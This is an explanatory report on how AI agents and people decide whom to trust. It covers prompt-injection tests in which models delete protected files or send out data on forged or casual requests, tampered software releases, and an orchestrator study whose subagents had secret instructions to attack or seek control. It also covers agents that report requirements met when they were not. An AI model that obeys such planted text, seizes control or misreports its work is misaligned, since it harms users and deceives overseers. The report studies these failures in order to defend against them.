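Three models appear in both this test and ClawSafety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ClawSafety e-mails worked 45 percent of the time and the forged notes in this test never worked. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the e-mails worked 55 and 75 percent of the time, and the forged notes always worked. However, these two models often deleted the files even when the note claimed no authority (in 62 and 36 percent of trials, respectively). A model's resistance evidently varies with the attack, so neither score should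 be treated as a general measure of how easily it is deceived.

The April scores are also out of date because newer models have replaced all five that Wei and colleagues tested on OpenClaw. The zeros in the later test are encouraging but narrow, because every trial used the same forged wording, placed in memory rather than in an e-mail. GPT-5.5 never obeyed the forged note, but in 84 percent of trials it obeyed a calm request, with no claim of authority, to clear temporary files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the deletion in 69 percent of trials when the order was the third item in a dull list of tasks.

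Other wordings also weakened the attack. Across 50 of them and 29 endpoints, the average rate was 1.2 percent under the rule Leong had fixed in advance, and 12.9 percent under a later rule that also counted attempts to delete the folder containing the protected one.

The effect of claiming authority varied between tests. When one note told them to delete files and another told them to keep the files, several older models, such as GPT-4.1, ignored the deletion note if it was plain but obeyed it every time if it claimed authority. Leong separately tested ten endpoints with no note against deletion, using a casual message from a colleague who claimed no rank and said the folder held only old scratch files. All ten obeyed it at least some of the time, and eight obeyed it in all 150 trials. Six of the ten obeyed it more often than they obeyed a forged order full of official language.

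That test did not prohibit the deletion, so agreeing to a polite request was not clearly a mistake. Leong reads the result as a readiness to act on unverified material. It fits with Varonis' casual request for a customer list and with the treasurer's success in ClawSafety. Newer models seem to have become wary of senders who insist that their message is important, but an attacker who sounds like an ordinary colleague still has a good chance of succeeding.

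### Organisations cannot work without trusting senders

One objection is that no organisation can check everything, and an agent that treated every e-mail as an attack would be useless. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent is useful because it follows the instructions in its workspace, and that attackers exploit this same behaviour.

The reply is right that the sender's name should count for something, but that doesn't mean it should settle the matter. The clerk should treat the name as evidence and weigh it against the other details of the request. The director's name makes it more likely that the company wants the payment, and an unfamiliar account number makes it less likely. If she treats the name as permission, she has no reason to consider the account number.

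A request that looks suspicious can still be more likely to be genuine than forged. Suppose a large company's clerks receive 10,000 payment requests under directors' names, of which 10 are forged. Eight of the forged requests ask for an urgent payment to a new account, and so do 1 percent of the genuine ones, or about 100. Of these roughly 108 requests, about 1 in 13 is forged.

| Requests the clerks check by phone | Calls | Time at 5 minutes each | Frauds they can catch |
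|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent payments to new accounts | 108 | 9 hours | 8 |
| All payments | 10,000 | 833 hours | 10 |

Even among the suspicious requests, more than nine in ten really do come from the director named. The name is therefore strong evidence, but it is still a poor basis for sending £8,400 to a stranger when a five-minute call would remove most of the doubt. The clerks can reasonably rely on the name for the other 9,892 requests, although they lose two payments by doing so. A company that handles much larger sums would set a different threshold for calling.

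An agent that refuses instructions from a source can still be misled by false claims from that source. In one ClawSafety comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a web page that told it to update a company database. It checked the claim against other files and refused. On a similar page, the attackers made no request and only stated that a security code did not match. The agent reported this false finding to a vice-president as a serious obstacle. Reporting problems was part of the agent's job, so the false statement did not look like an instruction. The comparison covered only single cases on one model.

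### Checks that do not depend on the message

The useful checks draw on something that the sender of the message did not provide. Which one the clerk needs depends on which premise she doubts. For a payment to a thief's account, the main ones would expose the following problems:

| Check | Forged sender | Hijacked account | No authority | Director deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sender's address or account number with the staff directory | Yes | No | No | No |
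| Call the director on a known number | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Look up who may order such a payment | No | No | Yes | No |
| Call the supplier on a known number | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A second-channel check means confirming a request by a different route from the one it came by. The recipient has to choose that route independently. Replying to the e-mail or calling the number in its signature doesn't count, because the sender supplied both. The video call at Arup was technically a second channel, but the thieves had supplied it. The employee exposed the fraud by contacting headquarters directly, after 15 transfers.

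She also has to ask the supplier, because only the supplier knows whether the account has changed. The director can confirm having sent the e-mail, but a director who believed a false notice sent in the supplier's name will confirm it sincerely.

The FBI describes a case in which a check of this sort recovered the money. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon lost over $6 million to a false payment instruction. FBI staff searched their records for the receiving account and found that it was the same account as in the Missouri case the month before. The receiving bank, which had already frozen the account, asked the city's bank to confirm that the instructions were valid. The city's bank found that they were not and recalled the transfer. The account number and the contact between the banks exposed the fraud, and the thieves could not influence either one through their e-mail.

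Recovering money after a fraudulent payment is not reliable, so it is better to check the request by phone before paying. In 2025, the FBI tried to have $1.16 billion frozen across 3,900 fraud cases and succeeded for 58 percent of the money.

### Fixed identifiers

Software can do some of this checking without asking anybody. It can identify a sender by something the sender cannot easily change, such as the full e-mail address as verified by the company's mail server, or the numeric ID behind a Discord name. Similarly, if the company keeps each supplier's account number in its own records, the payment software can use that number and ignore the one in the e-mail. A thief would then have to get the record changed, and the company can require a phone call before changing it.

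A fixed identifier does not help when the thief has taken over the account, because the address and number are then correct. A digital signature has the same limitation. In Leong's sandbox tests, software outside the model rejected all 750 notes that were unsigned, forged, altered or copied from earlier use. But if a legitimate program signs text that an attacker wrote, the signature is still valid. Leong writes that a signature shows who signed a record, "not whether its content carries authority".

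### Limiting what a message can reach

If some false requests will always get through, it makes sense to limit what each of them can obtain. Varonis recommends tying an agent's access to data to whoever triggered the task. A message from an outside address would give the agent access to very little, one from a verified colleague to more, and a direct instruction from the agent's own user to more still. For the accounts assistant, this would work roughly as follows:

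1. An e-mail arrives, and the mail server records whether it came from inside the company.
2. The software that runs the agent reads this record and opens only the files that such a sender's requests may need. For a supplier's e-mail, these would be that supplier's orders and invoices.
3. The agent reads the e-mail and works on it with those files.
4. If the e-mail persuades the agent to send out the customer list, the agent has no customer list to send.

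Before the agent reads the message, the software has to limit which files the agent can open. If the agent decided for itself how far to trust the sender, someone could get it to open more files by signing an e-mail "Dan".

Varonis also suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent writes to an address for the first time, which would have interrupted both of its successful attacks. The company says structural changes to the system worked better in its tests than changes to the instructions, but it gives no results for either of these two measures. Requiring approval would also bring back the difficulties of approval prompts. A person asked to approve sending "the export Dan asked for" may well trust the request because it seems to come from Dan, just as the agent did.

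Forwarded messages are harder to handle. If the finance director forwards a thief's e-mail to the accounts agent, the agent reads the thief's words with the director's level of access, because the director triggered the task. A stricter rule would set the agent's access by the least trusted text it has read during the task. But the agent would then lose access to most files whenever somebody forwarded it an outside e-mail, which happens throughout the day in an accounts department.

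Limits on an agent's access contain the damage from a false request, though they do not make the agent any better at recognising one. In 42 of Leong's sandbox trials, attacker-written text reached the model through a program that had valid permission to delete files in one folder. The model deleted files in that folder in 31 of those trials, but it never deleted anything outside the folder.

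## Trusting software because of who published it

The clerk can at least read the account number on a payment. Hardly anyone reads a program before running it, so people who install software rely even more on the publisher's name. The usual advice is to install only software from developers you know.

That advice lets the developer's name settle four separate claims:

- The developer publishes this software. Claude Code really is Anthropic's product, for instance.
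- This release is theirs. Somebody may have altered the file after the developer finished it, or issued a new one in the developer's name.
- The release does only what its description says. An honest developer can still build on a component that contains malicious code.
- Later updates will be as safe. Thieves take over accounts, owners sell projects, and many programs update themselves without asking.

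Even a program's stated publisher can be false. Some AI code editors recommended extensions (add-ons for the editor) under trusted names that nobody had registered in their marketplace. The security firm Koi registered one such name, which looked like Microsoft's, and published a harmless placeholder extension for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, more than 500 people installed it. The editors' makers have since fixed the problem.

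### The tampered Claude Code extension

In October 2026, people who chose the right product from the right company still received malicious code. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs a marketplace where users can get Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for roughly 11 hours on 29 October. At most 5,000 users received it.

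Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. An attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding agents' sessions. A few of those records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. There the attacker stole a credential and used it to put tampered copies in the marketplace's cache, which stores the files sent to users. Open VSX, the public registry from which the marketplace takes its extensions, never had the malicious version.

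Users had almost nothing to notice. The package was named anthropic.claude-code, and the attacker had inserted 66 lines ahead of the legitimate code, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Anyone whose extension updated automatically could have received the added code without making a decision.

The added code sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to enable remote login. The parts it left behind had familiar-looking names. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, a later Japanese version of the notice, lists a Mac component labelled "com.apple.sysmond" and a Windows task called "SysMon", which is also the name of a Microsoft monitoring tool.

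The published version numbers were also misleading for a time. The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and reported no evidence that others were affected. Cursor corrected this at 11:30 the next morning, adding 2.1.312 and specifying the Windows and macOS builds. Until then, a user with 2.1.312 could have compared the numbers and wrongly felt safe. The same notice included a command that searched for the attacker's login key, which should have worked for either version.

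Cursor said that Anthropic had not published the copy and that the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product, but acknowledged that the incident involved "credentials we issued, and systems we operate". A member of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), which cites The Register. Anthropic then released a clean version, 2.1.314.

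The two accounts agree and show why knowing the developer was not enough. A user who trusted Anthropic was also trusting Cursor to deliver the file and, without knowing it, Fireworks to protect a key.

### LiteLLM and the OVHcloud tool

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Companies often store their keys for those models in it. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published version 1.107.0, which stole passwords and keys.

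The attack began with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that someone at the company had put a master key in a public repository, which is an online folder for a project's code. Staff noticed quickly and removed the file. They also marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out what followed:

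1. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter LiteLLM's system for running agents. There the attacker found a GitHub access token with the powers of the organisation's owner, and used it to steal tokens from two engineers.
2. On the morning of 21 October, the attacker changed the release system so that it took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm".
3. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

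A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so it could release more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. Requiring two people added little protection once one thief held both of their tokens. The old rule would have forced the attacker to get past the device, although someone with an owner's powers might have been able to change that rule too.

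The malicious version ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, not only LiteLLM. It collected data including cloud logins, passwords saved in browsers and the keys to AI models, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. It sent them to an address that contained LiteLLM's name. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins.

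A simpler case involved OVHcloud, a French cloud company whose command-line tool lets customers manage their servers by typing commands. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the tool's release files with a program that steals secrets. Researchers say the account had been compromised since March. Checking which account had supplied the files would not have revealed the attack, because they came from the developer's real account.

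| Case | What the attacker controlled | What a check of the name would have found | First claim to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL placeholder (Koi's test) | An unregistered name | A familiar name with the wrong owner | The developer publishes this software |
| Claude Code extension | The marketplace's stored copies | The right product and publisher | This release is theirs |
| OVHcloud tool | A developer's account | The right project and account | This release is theirs |
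| LiteLLM | The release system | The right project, release system and signature | This release is theirs |

In the three October cases, the claim about what the software does then failed too, because none of the releases disclosed that it stole data or opened a computer to strangers. The claim about updates also failed at Cursor and LiteLLM, where people who had installed a clean version months earlier could receive the malicious one by keeping up to date.

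### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a release, much as Bybit's signers signed transactions. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed that exact file, which would help detect a tampered cache. If Anthropic had signed its extension and Cursor's editor had checked the signature, the 66 added lines would have made the check fail.

The signature gave no such protection at LiteLLM because, as Cornelißen points out, the official release system built and signed the malicious version. The signature correctly identified the release system, but users wanted to know whether LiteLLM's engineers had meant to release that code, and no signature from that system could show this.

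Trusted publishing, a related safeguard, removes the need for a long-lived password. A developer tells a package library in advance which repository may publish a package. When that repository's release system runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived signed statement identifying the repository, and the library accepts the package if the statement matches the developer's instructions.

LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026. In March, attackers used a token stolen through the security scanner Trivy to upload malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main library of Python packages. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the October attack, notes that LiteLLM then announced a new release process with a separate repository for releases and PyPI's trusted publishing. These changes address the theft of an upload token, but in October the attacker took over the release process itself,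 so the package came from exactly where PyPI expected it.

The check that matches a package to its repository can also fail. On npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, trusted publishing identified a repository by its name and not by its permanent ID number. If a developer gives up a GitHub name and a stranger registers it, a check of the name alone cannot tell them apart. An impostor exploited the same weakness on Discord, passing as an agent's owner by changing a display name.

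In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports that the security firm Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them. An attacker would not have needed to steal a password. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. If the totals are close to those round figures, the average package had fewer than 7,000 downloads, so most were probably obscure. Adebayo does not report that anyone had exploited the packages.

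Bloom also found that agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer at its large corporate customers, and could install close to 350 on a developer's computer. These figures exclude the further packages that each one brings with it. Bloom sells protection against this risk, so it has a reason to stress it, but even a much lower figure would mean nobody considers each publisher individually. Packages can also run their own programs during installation. As with the build scripts discussed earlier, an approval prompt that shows only the install command would omit these programs.

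An attacker can also try to choose the package for the agent. In research published on 22 October, Forever Security described an instruction file, left in a Downloads folder, that was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Agents are especially likely to follow files they treat as their own operating instructions, and attacks through such files succeeded most often in ClawSafety. The user may trust OpenAI but had no part in choosing the package.

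### Approving an agent because of its name

A person can give an outside program access to a work account without installing anything. The program sends them to a consent page that shows the program's name and the access it requests, such as reading mail or opening files. If they agree, the account provider gives the program a token that lets it use the account without their password. The token often works for weeks or months, so one approval can cover thousands of later actions.

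On many services, whoever registers a program chooses the name on that page. The page can therefore be genuine and its list of permissions accurate even when the program comes from a stranger. The fake timesheet program in Varonis' test used a real Google page in this way.

Criminals now use the same trick with AI agents. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in November that criminals were imitating agents to get into companies' systems, and warned readers to be careful which agents they approve. An agent is good cover for an attacker because employees expect new assistants to appear and to ask for broad access, since an assistant needs to read email to be of much use. The clerk would see nothing strange in a program called "Accounts Assistant" asking for access to her mailbox.

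Before agreeing, she would need to know who registered the program and whether her company ordered it. She can't learn either from the name, and she probably has no quick way to look them up. Her IT department does have a way, so it makes sense for a company to let only administrators approve new programs and to give staff a list of approved ones. The administrators then need to compare the program's registered ID with the supplier's, because an impostor can also copy a name on the list.

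### Agents that trust other agents by brand

An agent faces a similar choice when it acts as an orchestrator, which hands parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and decides whose answer to use. The orchestrator often sees a label naming the model behind each subagent.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested whether those labels affect who gets to act. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes more than it should. Each task had an orchestrator and four subagents. Three subagents were loyal to the user, and the fourth had secret instructions to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek more control. The orchestrator could change files only through a subagent, so it had to trust at least one.

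Some tasks hid the labels, some showed true ones and some showed false ones. A false label could swap two models' names, present a cheap model as a top one, or misstate whether a subagent came from the same model family as the orchestrator, such as GPT. The researchers ran eight orchestrators in up to three agent frameworks and obtained 27,826 usable runs. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs and agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96.

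These were the main effects of the labels in OpenCode, the framework that ran all eight orchestrators:

| False label | What happened | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator received the risky answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | The risky subagent got part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | The risky answer decided what ran | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | The risky subagent got part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
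| Top or cheap model | The orchestrator called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Mao and colleagues attribute these differences to the labels, but the models behind the labels may have changed as well. In all three examples the paper describes in detail, the false-label version also used a different set of models. Each situation has 63 tasks, exactly enough for one per combination of seven kinds of label, three secret goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. That is too few to repeat every combination with the same models.

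Another reason for caution is that false family labels got the risky subagent work about a quarter more often, yet the orchestrator received the risky answer nearly three times as often. Perhaps the models in the false-label tasks were more willing to carry out their secret instructions. The study is good evidence that orchestrators often let the wrong subagent act, but weaker evidence of how much the brand contributes to this.

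The researchers' headline figure is for runs in which another subagent contradicted the risky answer. The orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in 72 percent of those runs, on average across the 16 combinations of orchestrator and framework, with rates ranging from 48 to 100 percent. Such contradictions seem to have been rare, though. The researchers counted 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept control after a contradiction, which suggests that very roughly 1,000 of the 27,826 runs had one. Some of the rates for individual combinations may therefore be based on only a few runs.

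Consulting more subagents gave limited protection. When the orchestrator had to ask all four and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 percent. The risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5 percent when it changed afterwards.

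Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in each framework. The average severity of harm at the end of a run, on a scale where higher is worse, was as follows:

| Framework | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

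Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three frameworks, though only slightly in OpenClaw. The researchers think the proof made the labels more persuasive. That is plausible, since a subagent from a well-known brand can have bad instructions, just as a properly signed package can contain malicious code.

Hiding the labels helped more consistently than the other two defences and improved 20 of 24 scores. But two of the four scores that got worse measured final harm, which arguably matters most. Hiding the labels seems to make an orchestrator more alert to risk without reliably preventing damage. The paper's broader recommendation is that agents should use evidence to decide who may act, before an action becomes irreversible.

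### Reputation as a first filter

The developer's name still has some value as a safeguard. A developer with many users has more to lose from a malicious release, and more people looking at the code. To illustrate how much filtering by publisher could reduce the risk, suppose that one in 100 releases from unknown publishers is malicious, and one in 10,000 from well-known ones. These rates are invented. With them, a computer that installs 350 packages a month has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one malicious release that month if the publishers are all unknown, and about a 3 percent chance if they are all well known.

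Over a year, though, that 3 percent grows to about 34 percent. Attackers also have good reason to target trusted names. Koi's placeholder attracted about 500 installations, while the malicious LiteLLM had about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. Someone who follows the advice will encounter fewer attacks, but those will come from publishers they had no reason to doubt.

A company can add four measures that do not depend on the name.

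The simplest safeguard is to fix the version, so that software changes only when somebody decides it should. In the LiteLLM case on PyPI, the people at risk were those who installed the package without specifying a version. A version number is not always enough, because the attackers in the OVHcloud case replaced the files of an existing release, and those in the Cursor case put their code under the extension's ordinary version numbers. It is safer to record the file's hash, or fingerprint, and refuse any file that does not match. The hash must come from a copy that the company has good reason to trust, because a hash taken from a malicious copy would let that copy through.

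Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find a problem. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the LiteLLM attack 27 minutes after the release, and PyPI blocked the package after an hour and 44 minutes. Cursor needed about 11 hours. A one-day wait would have avoided both, provided that it was counted from when the file appeared and not from when the version number did. However, waiting also delays genuine security fixes by a day. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but it should confirm the urgency from a source other than the update's description, which an attacker can write.

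Narrow permissions limit the damage when a bad release gets through. Most users of the tampered Claude Code extension were not running it with administrator rights, so it could not turn on the remote login service it needed. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to those computers through that service. At LiteLLM, by contrast, a token meant to let agents propose code changes had an owner's full permissions, which made the whole attack possible.

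Behaviour checks look at what software does, whoever made it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scans for malicious code before an extension becomes available on Open VSX. Such a scan would have correctly passed Anthropic's extension, because the attacker later altered the copy in Cursor's cache. The user's own computer therefore needs a check too, such as an alarm when an extension adds a new login key.

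These alarms work best for software with a narrow job, such as a calculator, where a network connection is suspicious. Malicious code is much harder to detect in a coding agent because the agent normally reads files, runs commands and contacts servers all day. A company can make the alarms more precise by listing the folders and servers the agent needs and treating access to any others as a warning.

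## How to design an approval a person can judge

An approval is meaningful if the approver would refuse a harmful action and allow a harmless one. A clerk who always approves payments, or always refuses them, fails this test because the answer does not depend on the payment.

A company can measure how well its approvers tell harmless requests from harmful ones by taking the share of harmless requests they accept and subtracting the share of harmful requests they accept. A perfect approver scores 100 points. Anyone who ignores the request scores zero on average, whether they always say yes, always say no or toss a coin. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones, so they would have scored only 13.6 points even if they had approved every harmless command.

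Designers can run a rougher version of the test before they involve any approvers, by preparing two requests that differ only in the harmful detail and comparing the approval screens. If the screens are identical, the approval can't be meaningful. For example, the clerk sees the same one-line prompt whether the accounts assistant proposes paying the packaging firm's old account or a thief's account, so she can't tell the two payments apart however careful she is. Different screens don't guarantee a good decision, because the approver still has to notice the difference and know what it means.

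### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

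Under an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. An assistant that pays invoices would probably fall outside both groups.

Unlike the test above, Article 14 concerns what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. A company could teach its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out whether they would refuse a harmful action. Awareness may not change much either, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of incidents did not report being more careful. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for "effective"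 oversight.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The separation is important because approvals that all rely on one screen, as those of Bybit's three signers did, are not independent.

### How permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

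The clerk's prompt needs only one more field to show that an account number is new. Some harm is harder to show because it isn't in the proposed action at all. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor summary totals only, and instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead it to send raw invoice rows. The work might go like this:

1. The agent opens the supplier invoices, which it needs for the job.
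2. It reads the vendor's note, which is also part of the job.
3. It selects the raw invoice rows. It would have to do this to calculate totals, too.
4. It writes the rows to a file called report.csv, which stays inside the company.
5. It asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

An approver who saw these steps one at a time would have little reason to refuse any of them. Step 4 looks the most suspicious in hindsight, but an agent might well save raw rows as a harmless working copy. Step 5 would be what the user wanted if the file held totals. To see the violation, the approver has to connect step 5 with steps 3 and 4 and compare the result with the user's restriction.

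Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the action itself. Highlighting the recipient would help an approver catch the local violation but would not help with the cumulative one.

To make the connection, their software records where every file came from. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, so if the agent makes a file *f* from inputs *a* and *b*, the recorded ancestry of *f*, written *L*(*f*), includes everything in *L*(*a*) and *L*(*b*). The rule is deliberately cautious, so it keeps an input in the record even if the agent copied nothing from it.

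This caution alone can't distinguish a file of totals the user wanted from a file the user prohibited, because both come from the raw rows. The software therefore also has to check how the agent made the file and compare that with the user's restriction. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown. It returns unknown if part of the record is missing, so that a gap in the evidence doesn't count as a sign of safety.

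### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen on top of this record, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- **Bind the approval to the exact action.** This covers both faithful display and binding.
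- **Compose the consequence.** One statement joins the proposed action to the history that matters. In the example, it explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks missing evidence as missing.

The ledger describes the effect of an action but does not label it a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

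The researchers tested the ledger against three simpler screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each used one screen to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The fourth column below is the score described earlier, harmless approvals minus harmful ones.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Difference | Median time |
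|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of harmful requests fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more facts. The last two screens, the log and the ledger, arranged the same facts differently. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.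 The ledger's arrangement may therefore have made no difference to safety. Slightly firmer evidence suggests that it saved about five seconds per decision.

More information also made the job harder. Ratings on a standard workload scale rose from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0 with the ledger.

Like the browser game, the study contained a far higher share of harmful requests than real work does. Suppose the same rates held for 10,000 requests, of which 10 were harmful. People shown the ledger would stop between 7 and 8 of the harmful ones, compared with 4 or 5 for people shown the short description. They would also refuse about 1,400 harmless requests instead of about 800, and take roughly 47 more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments to new accounts, but it would be absurd for a coding agent's request to list the files in a folder.

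### Where the ledger failed

Even with the ledger, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. They approved 7 of the 40 local violations, although these were visible in the proposed action, and 22 of the 80 cumulative ones. With the log, volunteers approved 10 local violations and 29 cumulative ones.

The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account, but have not tested either. With only 30 decisions per screen, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

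The study assumed that the statement on the screen was correct, which gave the volunteers an advantage a clerk would not have. In real use, software has to work out the consequence first. In a separate test on 120 harmful requests, the software flagged 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but 60 of 80 when the attacks were designed to evade it and 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing.

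Nobody in the study saw a statement that was confident and wrong. Such a statement could do more harm than a bare prompt, because it would give the approver a reason to stop checking. Hossain and colleagues consider an experiment that tests such statements a necessary next step.

### Faster review can leave accuracy unchanged

In other research, better displays have given people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants judged the agent's finished work, which is easier than approving an action in advance because they could see the result.

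Participants still missed a lot. In the first study, they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. But participants' explanations support it, because many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the process looked reasonable, and a process can look reasonable even when one step is wrong.

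For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that showed the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
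| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, and none of it came from catching more errors. The reported averages are consistent only with participants accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers under each display. The new display made them faster at finding errors, but also more confident when they missed one. The rise in confidence is uncertain with so few participants, but an approval screen should not make people more confident in wrong answers.

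The green ticks on the new display may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the display from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a tick, which is a failure of faithful display. Hossain and colleagues' ledger, which drew on a separate recorder, seems to have made people's confidence slightly more accurate than the log did. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the source of the information explains their different results.

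Programmers had a similar problem in an October 2026 experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of that difference is the time it takes to fix something.

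### Approving a plan instead of each step

One way to make approvals easier to judge is to ask the user to approve a plan for the whole job before the agent starts. A plan is usually in plain language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. Reviewing every step is tiring, and only 30.8 percent of software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they review an agent's changes that way.

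Each method can miss something that the other would show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues, without experimental evidence, that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action, while a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the accounts assistant example, the clerk could sensibly approve a plan to pay every invoice that matches an order, but that plan would not include the thief's account number.

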